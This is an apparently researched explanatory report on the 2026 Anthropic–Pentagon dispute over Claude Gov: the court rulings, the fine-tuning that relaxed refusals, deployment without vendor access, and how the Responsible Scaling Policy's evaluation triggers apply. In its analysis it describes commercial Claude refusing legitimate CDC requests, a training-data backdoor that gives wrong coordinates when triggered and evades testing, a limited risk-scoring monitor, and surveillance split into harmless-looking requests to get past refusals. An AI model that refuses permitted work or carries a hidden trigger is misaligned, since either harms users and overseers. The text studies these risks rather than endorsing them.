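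Michael had set out the justification in a four-page memorandum dated March 2. He warned that Anthropic might tamper with its models, and he objected to terms that restricted the Pentagon more than the law did, to the "approval role" he thought the company wanted, and to its "hostile manner through the press". He also complained that Anthropic's leaders had questioned the use of Claude during active military operations. This turned out to refer to a remark an unnamed executive had made to a software vendor. Michael did not identify anything the company had done to stop the operation, and Amodei had already confirmed that Anthropic did not object to it.

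Negotiations continued after the designation. On the morning of March 4, Michael sent Amodei updated contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The next day, Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, described productive conversations about ways to serve the Pentagon within the two exceptions. A compromise may therefore have been possible, though the court's rulings do not show what the draft allowed. Amodei also apologized for the tone of a leaked internal post attacking the Pentagon and its new deal with OpenAI, a rival AI company. He had written the post within hours of the Trump and Hegseth announcements.

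### Conflicting rulings in California and Washington

On March 9, Anthropic sued in California over the presidential order, Hegseth's post and the § 3252 designation, and asked the federal appeals court in Washington to review the designation under the 2018 act. In the California case, which moved first, Judge Rita Lin granted a preliminary injunction on March 26 that restored the situation before the president's post. She did not require the Pentagon to use Claude, and left it free to switch suppliers by lawful means. The government appealed, but both sides later agreed to pause that appeal until the Washington court ruled.

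On August 27, Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its speech, and had denied it a fair chance to respond. She also found that the § 3252 designation violated the statute. In her view, openly insisting on contract terms did not make an American company a likely saboteur. She rejected Anthropic's claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and ruled for several agencies on particular claims.

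Much of the case depended on whether the government was punishing Anthropic for its public criticism or reacting to its position on the contract. The government argued that it would have seen the same risk if the company had refused quietly. Hegseth's ultimatum gave this argument weight, because it demanded a contract term and did not ask Anthropic to stop talking to the press. In the August ruling, Lin answered that Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for two years without anyone at the Pentagon calling it untrustworthy. Hegseth raised the idea of a designation only after the dispute became public. The government had also said in a filing that it feared Anthropic would secretly alter its models regardless of the Pentagon's contractual rights, which Lin took as a concession that accepting the terms would not have protected the company.

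Lin also counted the government's later conduct against it, citing Michael's March 4 email and the administration's interest in Mythos, a powerful new model that Anthropic offered for defensive cybersecurity work in April. News reports at the time indicated that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying the model.

The appeals court in Washington was more deferential from the start. On April 8 it declined to suspend the designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of courts managing how the Pentagon obtains vital technology during a war. Anthropic, however, told the California court that the government's measures, taken together, could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

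The appeals court upheld the designation 2–1 on September 25, with Judge Karen Henderson dissenting. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority" under the 2018 act or the Constitution, because balancing the risks of new technology was part of his job. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as finding "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that keeping Claude in its systems posed a risk the statute covers.

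The two courts were applying different statutes, so one designation could be lawful and the other unlawful. Their rulings are harder to reconcile on the Constitution, since Anthropic had raised free speech and due process in both cases. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, based partly on this conflict. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the majority had given the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. Anthropic also argued that Hegseth had not given it the notice and opportunity to respond that Congress required.

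Anthropic has some support for a rehearing. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticized the majority for relying on a dictionary at key points when Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat. Former CIA director Leon Panetta was among those who urged the full court to take the case, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*. The full court had not announced a decision when Morse wrote about the petition on November 20. Until it does, the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its own systems under the 2018 act, while the California ruling protects Anthropic from the president's wider ban.

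### What the exceptions depended on

The tailoring clause in the public Usage Policy leaves the terms of a government contract to Anthropic's judgment, but in practice they also depended on how much each side needed the other. Anthropic appears to have offered to drop most of its restrictions during ordinary negotiations, before anyone had threatened it. The far more serious threats that followed did not make it publicly abandon the last two. A company can evidently keep a restriction in a contract if it is willing to lose the customer, but Anthropic does not seem to have been willing to do so over the June 2024 bans on weapons design, disinformation and censorship.

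Even a complete victory in court would not preserve the two restrictions, because the Pentagon may drop Claude and hire a supplier that allows "all lawful uses", as Anthropic and Judge Lin both accept. Hegseth said in February that he had many such suppliers to choose from, and OpenAI announced its deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. The restrictions can keep Claude out of mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, but they cannot stop the military from pursuing either without Claude.

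The appeals ruling may also make other suppliers more cautious about setting conditions. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that more kinds of conduct can now count as a supply chain risk and that contractors face greater uncertainty. Under the Pentagon's January memorandum, a supplier that wants a restriction must already ask for a departure from standard terms, and it must now also consider that it could be excluded.

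Neither side appears to have invoked the RSP. Amodei did not mention it in his statements of February 26 and March 5, and it does not appear in the complaint's account of the negotiations or the court's account of the facts. The closest reference in the complaint is a remark that Claude Gov undergoes "rigorous safety testing". The omission is unsurprising, because the dispute was about permitted uses, and there is no sign that the Pentagon asked the company to stop testing its models for catastrophic risks. Version 3.0 of the RSP took effect on February 24, the day of Hegseth's ultimatum, but nothing in the public record connects the two.

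## What the Claude Gov models are and how they differ

### From ordinary Claude to a custom version

Claude Gov differs from the public Claude in its training as well as in its contract terms, which were the subject of the dispute with the Pentagon. Agencies doing classified work started with the public model in 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon began using Claude Gov in March 2025.

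Anthropic announced the models about three months later, when agencies "at the highest level of U.S. national security" had already deployed them. The company wrote that it had built them based on direct feedback from its government customers. Much of that feedback probably came from the months when agencies tried ordinary Claude on secret material. A footnote in Anthropic's complaint dates the announcement to June 2026, which is plainly a slip for 2025, because the company filed the complaint three months before that date. FedScoop covered the announcement in *Anthropic drops Claude Gov for natsec customers*. OpenAI released ChatGPT Gov, a rival product for agencies, the same year.

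In the same complaint, Anthropic called the model on classified networks "a custom fine-tuned version of Claude". Fine-tuning means training an existing model further. A developer first trains a model on a very large body of text, which gives it most of its knowledge of languages, programming and the world. The developer then prepares a much smaller set of examples, each pairing a request with a good answer. For each example, software measures how likely the model is to produce the answer and adjusts the model's weights slightly to make that answer more likely. In another method, the model writes several answers, a person or a second model scores them, and the software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. After many such adjustments, the developer has a new version of the model that behaves differently but keeps most of what the original had learned.

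Claude Gov is therefore a version of Claude with modified weights, not just the public model under a different contract. Anthropic has not said whether the training examples included real classified documents. It may not have needed them, since invented documents with realistic markings could teach a model much the same behavior.

### The four announced differences

Anthropic listed four improvements in the Claude Gov models in June 2025. Some change the models' capabilities, and others make them answer requests they would otherwise refuse.

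Claude Gov models handle classified material better in the sense that they are more willing to work with it. Anthropic explained that they "refuse less when engaging with classified information". Ordinary Claude can also read a secret report, because a classification marking doesn't make the text harder to understand. The court's remark that Claude Gov "can" analyze documents marked "Top Secret" makes this sound like a skill that the public model lacks.

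Better understanding of intelligence and defense documents is an improvement in ability. Intelligence reports are full of abbreviations, code names and set phrases, and an analyst who reads "moderate confidence" as everyday English may misjudge the whole report. Training on suitable examples could teach a model these conventions. It might reduce refusals as a side effect, since a model trained on thousands of routine military documents is less likely to treat the next one as suspicious.

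Proficiency in languages and dialects is also an ability, though Anthropic did not name the languages. Fine-tuning works well for bringing out knowledge that a model already has, but a dialect that barely appears in the original training data needs a lot of new text. How much the model improved would depend on how much of that text Anthropic could get.

It is harder to tell whether the cybersecurity improvement is a new ability or a relaxation of Claude's refusals. Anthropic described it as an ability, better interpretation of complex data for intelligence analysis, which might mean working out from network records who broke into a system. But public models also refuse some requests about hacking, because explaining an attack can help someone carry it out. By January 2026 the Pentagon's terms permitted offensive cyber operations, and that permission would have been little use if the model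 refused to assist. Presumably Anthropic had either relaxed Claude's refusals in this area or judged that the ordinary ones left the Pentagon enough room, but the public record does not show which.

Anthropic gave no test scores for any of the four, so outsiders cannot tell how large the differences are.

### How training produces refusals and relaxes them

After initial training, a language model has no particular tendency to refuse requests. If a user asks how to make nerve gas, it continues the text in whatever way its training data makes likely, which may well be an answer. To teach it to refuse, developers collect many requests, some dangerous and others harmless but similar in wording. People, or another model applying written principles, then compare possible answers, preferring refusals for the dangerous requests and real help for the harmless ones. Further training makes the preferred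 answers more likely.

From this training, the model learns which features of a request tend to go with a refusal, and it extends the pattern to requests its trainers never considered. There is no list of banned topics that somebody could later edit. The model can also apply the pattern to harmless requests, such as a programmer's question about how to kill a process. The refusals that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention ran into in 2025 may have been errors of this kind, because a public health agency has to ask about dangerous germs and its questions can resemble those of someone who intends harm. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California attributed the refusals to the agency's use of the commercial model instead of a tailored Claude Gov one, but did not describe the prompts.

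Similarly, someone who pastes a document marked Top Secret into the public service may well have obtained it from a leak or removed it from a secure system. Claude cannot check whether the person has a clearance or whether the document is genuine, so refusing is a reasonable default. On a classified network, that default is nearly always wrong, because the users have clearances and the markings appear on their routine paperwork. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in the Washington case in April, acknowledges that standard commercial versions may refuse such material because of their guardrails.

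The easiest remedy is to tell the model, in the standing instructions it receives with every conversation, that its users have clearances. This takes no training, but the model's existing training may still lead it to refuse some requests. Fine-tuning is more dependable. To relax refusals narrowly, a developer would reward helpful answers to requests involving classified documents, while mixing in many requests that the model should still refuse, such as one for a nerve gas recipe, classified or not. Testers would then check both groups, because all these tendencies share the same weights and loosening one can accidentally loosen others.

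A developer can also relax refusals broadly, either by rewarding help across a whole field such as military planning or by leaving out refusal training altogether. AI companies use the second method to make "helpful-only" models for internal use, to find out what a model could do for a determined attacker. Claude Gov does not appear to be a helpful-only model, since Anthropic describes it as refusing less, which implies that it still refuses some requests.

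### Narrow and broad descriptions of the change

Anthropic's descriptions of how far it relaxed Claude Gov's refusals do not match. The June 2025 announcement mentions only classified information. In the complaint nine months later, Anthropic wrote that Claude Gov was less prone to refuse requests "that would be prohibited in the civilian context", and gave classified documents, military operations and threat analysis as examples.

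The narrow description is about the material the model handles, and the broad one is about the purpose of the work. If an officer asked for a plan, based only on commercial maps, to destroy a bridge, nothing in the request would be classified, so a model with the narrow change might refuse as readily as the public Claude. A model that fits the complaint's broader description would be more likely to help. The complaint gives its three items only as examples, so the change could also cover other uses that Anthropic forbids to civilians.

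The models may have changed between the two documents. The Pentagon's permissions grew during those months, which gave Anthropic a reason to bring newer versions into line with them. The broad description may also have been accurate from the start, with Anthropic choosing the milder one for the public. In the announcement, Anthropic suggested using the models for strategic planning, operational support and threat assessment, and a model that tended to refuse military work would have been a poor choice for those tasks. By the time of the complaint, the company wanted to show a judge how accommodating it had been. In its appeal brief, it mentioned classified material again, but only as an example of Claude Gov's "different safety guardrails".

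The broad description is probably more accurate for early 2026, because Anthropic made it in a lawsuit against a customer that could test the model. But it doesn't cover how often Claude Gov refuses requests or which ones it refuses.

In particular, it does not show whether Claude Gov would refuse the two uses that Anthropic and the Pentagon disputed. Anthropic stated in the complaint that it had neither developed the models nor trained Claude for lethal autonomous warfare without human oversight. But that doesn't mean Claude was trained to refuse such use.

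*The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn't Make* (Özden, 2026) assumes that Claude's training would have been an obstacle for the Pentagon. On this view, Anthropic would have had to create new models that accept mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons to satisfy the Pentagon, because training Claude involves expressing values. Özden compares this to *303 Creative v. Elenis*, in which the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not force a designer to create websites expressing messages she opposed.

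The legal argument rests on a doubtful factual premise. The Pentagon demanded a change in contract wording, and the court found that the existing limit was purely contractual. Both facts are hard to reconcile with a model that reliably refused the work. Claude Gov might still refuse some such requests, but neither side seems to have counted on it. *We're Talking About Terms of Use, But the Issue is Embedded Judgment* (2026) also treats the dispute as being about permitted uses, and predicts that many militaries will insist on influencing and auditing the later stages of training for the models they buy.

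### The scope of Claude's constitution

Anthropic publishes a document it calls a constitution, which describes the values and character it wants Claude to have, and uses it in training. The January 2026 version, *Claude’s constitution*, covers the company's "mainline, general-access Claude models". Anthropic says in it that some models for specialized uses "don't fully fit" the constitution, and that it will continue to evaluate how best to ensure its models meet the document's core objectives.

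The clause doesn't mention Claude Gov or the military, but Claude Gov is a specialized model that the public cannot use, so on any natural reading it falls outside the constitution's stated scope. The first Claude Gov models also predate this version of the constitution by about ten months.

A model outside the constitution's scope may still share its values. If Anthropic fine-tuned a later Claude Gov from a model it had already trained on the constitution, the new version would start with most of the same tendencies. The phrase "don't fully fit" also suggests a partial overlap. Outsiders don't know which parts Anthropic changed. Reason magazine wrote that the company had not disclosed the government models' modified constitutions. This assumes that such documents exist, but Anthropic could have used the usual constitution and added examples of military and intelligence work.

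Nossel makes a harsher criticism in *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and Claude's Split Personality*, arguing that Anthropic implicitly acknowledges two Claudes, one with firm ethical constraints and another "available to do just about anything the Pentagon says". The scope clause supports her point about two standards. Her description of the second Claude goes too far, because Anthropic accepted a break with the Pentagon to keep two restrictions. But those restrictions were in the contract, and a reader of the constitution still learns little about what the model itself would do on a military network.

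### Claude Gov and Claude for Government

Claude Gov is a set of models, while Claude for Government is an application for using Claude. According to Anthropic's product page, *Claude for government*, the application runs on users' desktops and connects to a secure environment within Palantir's own. It typically receives new Claude models shortly after their commercial release. A county clerk who uses it therefore gets much the same Claude as a private company does, presumably with the same trained refusals.

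| | Claude Gov | Claude for Government |
|---|---|---|
| What it is | Custom fine-tuned models | An application that runs commercial models |
| Who can use it | National security customers in classified environments | Federal, state and local agencies, and organizations that support their work |
| Where it runs | Classified networks | FedRAMP High environment; classified use in pilot |
| How users reach it | Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service for AI models, and partner platforms | Desktop application |

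This distinction may be less clear in the classified pilot, because Anthropic does not specify whether the application runs commercial models or Claude Gov there. Anthropic's earlier product page, *Responsible AI that meets government needs*, listed the two products separately, along with the pilot.

The California court mixed up the two products when it described the August 2025 agreement with the General Services Administration (GSA), which covered all three branches of government. GSA (2025) announced the agreement as including Claude for Enterprise, the business version, and Claude for Government, which it described as suitable for sensitive unclassified work. The reseller Carahsoft advertised the offer, priced at $1 per organization, as covering "Haiku and Sonnet base models only". A later passage of the August order mentions that the Department of Veterans Affairs suspended its access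 to Claude for Government in March 2026.

Read literally, the court's orders suggest that Anthropic had offered judges and congressional staff a version of Claude with relaxed refusals for military work, when it had offered them the ordinary version. The mistake had no visible effect on the court's legal conclusions.

Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA to bring Claude to all levels* (2026) reports that about 500 federal, state and local organizations use Claude, and that weekly users of Claude for Government, as distinct from Claude Gov, rose about eightfold between February and October. No comparable figures for Claude Gov appear to be public.

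### Base models, versions and users

Anthropic did not name a base model or a version number when it announced Claude Gov. The company released Claude 4 in May 2025, so the models that the Pentagon began using in March probably came from the Claude 3 generation. Those in use by June could have come from Claude 3 or Claude 4. Anthropic referred to "models" in the plural, which implies at least two, perhaps of different sizes like its public models.

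According to the August order, nobody can update a Claude model like conventional software, and Anthropic must train a new one to replace it completely. Claude Gov users therefore get an improvement made to the public Claude only when they receive a new model. There is no public list of releases to show whether Claude Gov lags months behind the public models or keeps pace with them.

The Pentagon is the only agency the court identified as a Claude Gov user. Other agencies probably have the models too, since Anthropic's June 2025 announcement referred to agencies in the plural, but it did not name any. According to Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus*, a person familiar with the product said that month that the models could operate in top secret environments. Anthropic's product page now lists Claude in both the Secret and Top Secret regions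 of Amazon's cloud, while an Anthropic FAQ mentions only the Secret region. The product page calls the model in those regions "Claude", but its table of offerings marks only the Gov models as available for classified work through Amazon Bedrock, so the model is presumably Claude Gov.

### Mythos in the intelligence agencies

The most widely reported intelligence use of Anthropic's technology in 2026 involved the cybersecurity model Mythos. According to the August order, Anthropic briefed senior officials on Mythos, extended access to government partners, and committed substantial resources to securing critical software, at no charge to national security customers. NASA and the National Security Agency (NSA) reportedly began deploying the model in the spring.

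In June, a US official confirmed that Mythos had found weaknesses in classified government systems, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*. Senator Mark Warner had gone further at a June 11 hearing, saying that Mythos had broken into nearly all of the government's classified systems in hours, not weeks. He attributed this to General Joshua Rudd, who heads the NSA and US Cyber Command. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment, so the scale of the break-ins rests on Warner's secondhand account.

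These models were probably not Claude Gov variants. Neither the court nor the Associated Press described them that way, and Anthropic supplied Mythos under the same name to private organizations, including the consulting firm Booz Allen, where an analyst used Claude Mythos Preview to review production systems. Mythos also had a public counterpart, Fable, which the Associated Press described as a limited version. The restrictions on Mythos came from fears of misuse, whereas Anthropic built Claude Gov for particular government work.

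Anthropic kept Mythos's ordinary name when it brought the model to Amazon's government cloud. Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (November 30, 2026) announces that approved security teams can use Mythos 5.2 in AWS GovCloud, alongside the commercial models Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. Mythos had not been available there before, so the NSA must have obtained it some other way in the spring.

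The NSA may have run a copy of Mythos 5 on its own classified network. *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on June 23 that some of the agency had lost the model, which implies that the rest still had it. Yet earlier that month Anthropic had disabled Mythos 5 for all its customers to comply with a government directive against access by foreign nationals. Any part of the NSA that kept the model was therefore probably using a copy that Anthropic could not switch off. If so, the NSA received Mythos in much the same way as the Pentagon received Claude Gov, but this would not show that Anthropic had retrained the model for classified work.

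## What Anthropic can see and change after deployment

### Delivery, testing and logs

When a company uses the public Claude, its prompts go to servers where Anthropic's filters can screen them. Anthropic can also replace the model or cut off the company's access. Anthropic can do none of this on the Pentagon's classified networks. Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that Claude runs there on systems such as "air-gapped, classified cloud systems operated by third-party defense contractors". An air-gapped system has no internet connection, so users' prompts stay inside it, and only someone with authority over the system can bring in a new model.

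Anthropic's role in deployment ends when it hands a model to the Pentagon or a main contractor. According to the August order, the cloud providers and the Pentagon then test the model's security and evaluate its behavior. Testers write prompts that imitate real work and compare the answers with baseline results and what people would write. Anthropic does not run or supervise these evaluations, though it responds to the Pentagon's feedback and requests. Military users get the model only after the Pentagon approves it.

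The same process applies to every new Claude model, and Anthropic cannot send out small patches between models. The Pentagon can also decline a new model and keep the one it has.

Users' prompts remain on the network, where Anthropic cannot read them. Claude Gov has a limited monitoring tool that scores prompts for risk and records the scores. The tool cannot block a request or change the model's behavior, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. The court's description does not cover who can see them, what produces a high score or whether anyone has to act on one. The contractor that runs the system and the Pentagon are the most likely to hold these records.

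### The sworn evidence on access

In one of several declarations to the California court, Ramasamy responded to a memorandum by Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief negotiator, who had warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Ramasamy swore that Anthropic had no ability to "access, alter, or shut down the deployed model". He added that a deployed model does not change or degrade on its own.

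Ramasamy works for Anthropic, so his word alone would not be conclusive, but the Pentagon and its contractors controlled the systems he described and could check his statements. Michael did not dispute them in a further declaration he filed on the day of the March hearing. The government's lawyer told the judge he was unaware of the Pentagon having any knowledge that Anthropic could modify its products without consent, and that the Pentagon was conducting an audit to find out. By August the government had backed away from the claim of backdoor access and was relying on Ramasamy's description of the testing in its own arguments.

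Anthropic repeated the evidence in April in the Washington case, where the appeals judges had asked both sides how Claude operates after the Pentagon deploys it. Newsday reported that the 96-page filing was meant to address some of the court's questions. In it, Anthropic stated that it had "no back door or remote kill switch", that its staff could not log in to a Pentagon system to modify or disable a model, and that it could not operate or read any classifiers or other monitoring systems there. In practice, it said, it could influence Claude's operation for the Pentagon "only prior to operational deployment".

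Some of Anthropic's wording is narrower than the phrase "no kill switch" suggests. The company told the appeals court that it could not push "undisclosed or unsanctioned changes", which does not rule out changes the Pentagon has approved. It claimed to lack "direct visibility" into how the Pentagon uses Claude, but it may still learn about that use indirectly. One of its executives knew enough about a military operation, perhaps only from news reports, to question Claude's role in it when talking to a software vendor.

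Michael also submitted a new declaration in the Washington case, listing ways Anthropic could affect its models before and after delivery. One issue was Anthropic's engineers, some of whom have security clearances. Anthropic answered that these engineers could reach a deployed model only if the Pentagon gave them access, and would then work under the Pentagon's direction and oversight.

All this evidence concerns the Pentagon. Intelligence agencies outside it presumably have similar arrangements, because they also keep secret work on isolated networks, but nobody has described those arrangements in court.

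### Influence through training and updates

The government's argument about training was better than its argument about a kill switch. It held that a vendor that trained a model does not need access to the running model to shape its behavior. The officials who recommended the designation in March pointed to Anthropic's "ability and necessity to continuously update" its product. In his memorandum, Michael warned that someone with privileged access could subtly poison the training data to introduce an unwanted function. The government later argued that Anthropic could secretly alter a model's behavior before delivery to reflect the company's moral and policy judgments.

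This is technically possible. A developer could add training examples that give slightly wrong coordinates when a prompt mentions a certain town and correct ones otherwise, and the model would learn both patterns. A tester who never mentioned the town would see nothing unusual, and examining the weights might not help, because nobody can reliably infer a large model's behavior from them. Nothing in the public record suggests that Anthropic has done anything like this.

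The Pentagon's tests should catch a model that has become generally worse at its work or that refuses a common type of request. Anthropic pointed out that the government can test any aspect of the model's behavior directly. But testers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible prompts, so they are much less likely to catch a change designed to appear rarely. The California court noted that the Pentagon had not explained in its record why testing would be insufficient to find hidden biases. The Pentagon should have explained this, but the omission doesn't mean the tests are adequate.

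Michael's memorandum also warned of "drift", in which Claude would degrade as Anthropic introduced new data. By Ramasamy's account, a deployed model wouldn't degrade this way because its weights stay fixed. But it can still become less useful as its knowledge goes out of date. It may not know about a new missile or foreign minister, for example. Newer models are also usually more capable. The Pentagon therefore has good reason to keep accepting replacements, and each one gives Anthropic another opportunity to shape how Claude behaves.

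Most of that influence is a normal part of building the product. Anthropic has to decide which requests Claude Gov will refuse, and those decisions affect what an officer can do with it. According to Lawfare, a legal publication, the government is concerned about *undisclosed* guardrails. If the Pentagon knows what the model will refuse, it can ask for a different model or choose another supplier, but an unexpected refusal could disrupt an operation.

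Even an honest developer's training can accidentally interfere with a government customer's work. The government's lawyers repeatedly cited a 2025 episode when Claude refused prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found nothing to indicate that the agency thought Anthropic had introduced these limits maliciously or even negligently. The episode involved the commercial model, not Claude Gov, but it is a reason to test models carefully whether or not the Pentagon trusts Anthropic.

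### How the courts treated a vendor's influence

Judge Rita Lin, in California, accepted that a supplier could do harm through an update. In August she observed that many defense IT vendors could try to introduce unwanted functions without detection. In her view, that ability could not justify singling out Anthropic, and the government had given no sound reason to think the company would use it. The government had conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

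In its April order, which The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, reproduced in part, the appeals court in Washington noted that the Pentagon relied on Anthropic for regular updates to Claude. At the May hearing, Anthropic's lawyer argued that the government could choose not to buy a model that failed to meet its needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The same reasoning applies to a new version that the Pentagon distrusts, although refusing it would mean keeping an older model or switching suppliers.

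In September the majority sided with the Pentagon. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the judges found sufficient grounds for the department's conclusion that continuing to integrate Claude into its systems was a national security risk covered by the law. If the risk lay in continuing to use Claude, the court could believe everything Ramasamy had sworn and still rule against Anthropic, because the company will still train the next model even if it cannot alter the one already deployed.

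The wording of the statutes may also have mattered. The statute in the California case covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system, while the statute in the Washington case says "otherwise manipulate". Training a model to follow the developer's views rather than the customer's fits the second phrase more easily. Anthropic argued that "manipulate" still implied intentional, underhanded conduct, and that it had stated its restrictions openly. It added that a real saboteur would have quietly accepted the Pentagon's terms and stayed in the supply chain.

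The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse summarizes Judge Karen Henderson's dissent as arguing that Anthropic "did fall within" the statute's definition of a supply chain risk. The majority reached that same conclusion, so the summary probably omits a "not". If she did argue that Anthropic fell outside the definition, the summary does not show whether she doubted Anthropic's ability to manipulate its models or only its willingness.

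Anthropic's evidence that it cannot interfere with a running model is convincing, but the government is right that training gives a developer influence over the next one. The government's case that Anthropic has a motive for sabotage is weaker. Officials kept Claude in military use for months and went on negotiating, which makes little sense if they seriously expected sabotage. Those decisions make more sense if officials saw a longer-term risk in depending on a company they disagreed with, but that risk exists with any important supplier.

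### Detecting and punishing a breach

If a commercial customer uses Claude to plan a cyberattack, Anthropic's real-time safeguards and reviewers may catch it. The company can then end the customer's access with immediate effect. These checks miss some misuse, but Anthropic can run them without anyone's permission.

Anthropic cannot carry out any of these steps itself on a classified network. It told the appeals court that it could not enforce its usage policy in the Pentagon's operational deployments. Detecting a breach depends on the model and on people who work for the Pentagon or its contractors.

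The contract still matters, because most officials and contractors presumably try to follow the terms they work under, and their lawyers can tell them what those terms forbid. It is harder for Anthropic to punish a breach. The platform partners had agreed to the usage terms for Pentagon work, so Anthropic might have to pursue a partner such as Palantir, which it relies on to reach military customers. The remedies in those agreements are not public. Anthropic could presumably sue or refuse to renew, but it would first need evidence, much of which would be classified.

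Anthropic's strongest sanction is probably to withhold the next model. This would hurt a customer that depends on regular updates, but the breach could continue because the copy already on the network would keep running. Withholding the model would also look much like what the Pentagon said it feared, which was a supplier using the military's dependence to influence operations. Anthropic would find the threat awkward to make, having just denied that it wanted a veto.

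Claude's refusals are the only safeguard that works at the moment of use without anyone watching. But Anthropic relaxed them for Claude Gov, and it is not known whether the model would refuse either of the two uses still in dispute. Even a model with strict refusals has only the information users give it. An agency could build a surveillance system from thousands of separate requests, each for a summary of one person's travel records. Any single request might look like part of a lawful investigation, and the model would have no information about how many others there were.

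Anthropic's cleared engineers might notice a problem while helping the Pentagon with a deployment. But they would be there for technical work, and only for as long as the Pentagon wanted them. Secrecy rules would normally prevent them from describing a classified program to colleagues without clearances, who may include the people responsible for enforcing the Usage Policy. An engineer with concerns would probably have to raise them inside the government.

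The contractors' records are a more promising source, because whoever operates the network could keep full logs and review the risk scores. But a high score means only that a prompt looked risky, and much permitted work on a military network must look risky. A score designed to flag dangerous requests might also miss surveillance, since requests to sort location records look harmless. The contractor would also be reporting on its own customer, and there is no public evidence that any partner must tell Anthropic about a suspected breach.

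The government has its own overseers, including military lawyers, inspectors general and congressional committees. They have clearances and legal powers that Anthropic lacks, and they are the best protection against illegal use. But their main job is to enforce the law, and Anthropic's two restrictions matter most where they forbid something the law allows. For example, an agency that analyzed purchased data on millions of Americans might break Anthropic's terms without doing anything an inspector general would report.

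### The cost of having no access

Anthropic told the courts that it could neither control the deployed model nor directly see how it was used. This helped it answer the sabotage charge, because a company that cannot see a military operation is less able to interfere with it. It also meant that Anthropic could not see whether its customer had committed a violation. A company could receive reports on a model's use without being able to change anything.

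This weakens some of the reassurances both sides have offered. During the negotiations, Dario Amodei told the Pentagon that he knew of no case where the restrictions had obstructed a military operation. He may well have been right, but he would have known of such a case only if someone had told him. Anthropic would likewise learn of a breach only if someone reported it, so the lack of any public report that the Pentagon has used Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons is weak evidence that it hasn't. Anthropic promised in 2024 to evaluate its government partnerships regularly, but on classified networks those evaluations must rely largely on what agencies and contractors choose to share.

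Some controls could work without giving Anthropic access. In its appeal, Anthropic said the Pentagon could have considered milder measures, including mission-specific limits on deployment and "operational controls tied to specific uses." It suggested these to ease the Pentagon's fear of a veto, but similar controls could enforce Anthropic's restrictions. For example, a contractor could keep Claude disconnected from weapons that fire without human approval, or limit how many Americans' records it can process. An independent auditor with clearances could check the settings and tell Anthropic only whether they were in place. The Pentagon would have to agree to these controls, and by early 2026 it wanted to remove the restrictions.

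## Whether the Responsible Scaling Policy's evaluations applied

Whether the Responsible Scaling Policy required Anthropic to test Claude Gov, and how thoroughly, depends on which version of the policy was in force and how much the model differed from those Anthropic had already tested. Testing before delivery matters because Anthropic cannot withdraw the model from a classified network or monitor its use there. If testers miss a dangerous ability, it may stay in use for as long as the customer keeps the model.

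### The triggers in force in 2025

Versions 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* each applied at some point between March 2025, when the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, and the public announcement in June. They differ on some thresholds and security requirements but have the same rules on when to test.

Under those rules, a model needs a full evaluation if it is "notably more capable" than the last one evaluated in full, meaning either "4x or more in Effective Compute" or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. By Anthropic's definition, a model meets the compute threshold if it performs at least as well as the older model would have with four times the training compute.

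The second trigger also covers better prompting and better software for running the model as an agent. Anthropic counts the six months in calendar time because it has no good measure of how much these improvements add to the model's capabilities.

The Responsible Scaling Policy's evaluation rules cover both new and existing models, with no exemption for government models, so they applied to Claude Gov as they did to public models. But under these rules, a fine-tuned variant doesn't automatically count as a new model that needs its own evaluation.

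Anthropic did plan for fine-tuning in two other places. Its full evaluations leave a safety margin in case someone later makes the model more dangerous, either by modifying it through one of Anthropic's fine-tuning products or by stealing it. A full evaluation should therefore cover the versions likely to be derived from a model for some months. When customers fine-tune Claude through those products, Anthropic also runs an automated check that the model's harmlessness training has not degraded. As worded, that check does not apply to Claude Gov, which Anthropic fine-tuned itself. It would also be awkward to apply, since Anthropic weakened some of the refusals on purpose.

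### A worked example

Suppose Anthropic has fully evaluated a public model that scores 50 points on a combined set of automated tests, and that each doubling of training compute adds about 5 points. Four times the compute is two doublings, so a later model would need 60 points to set off the effective-compute trigger. These numbers are invented.

Anthropic then fine-tunes the model on a few thousand practice requests for an intelligence agency, and the variant scores 52. At five points per doubling of compute, the two-point gain is equivalent to using 2^0.4, or about 1.3, times the compute. If Anthropic finishes the work two months after the full evaluation, neither trigger applies, and it can deliver the variant without repeating the evaluation. The table compares this case with two others.

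| Hypothetical variant | Score | Effective compute relative to the tested model | Months of accumulated improvements | Full evaluation required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
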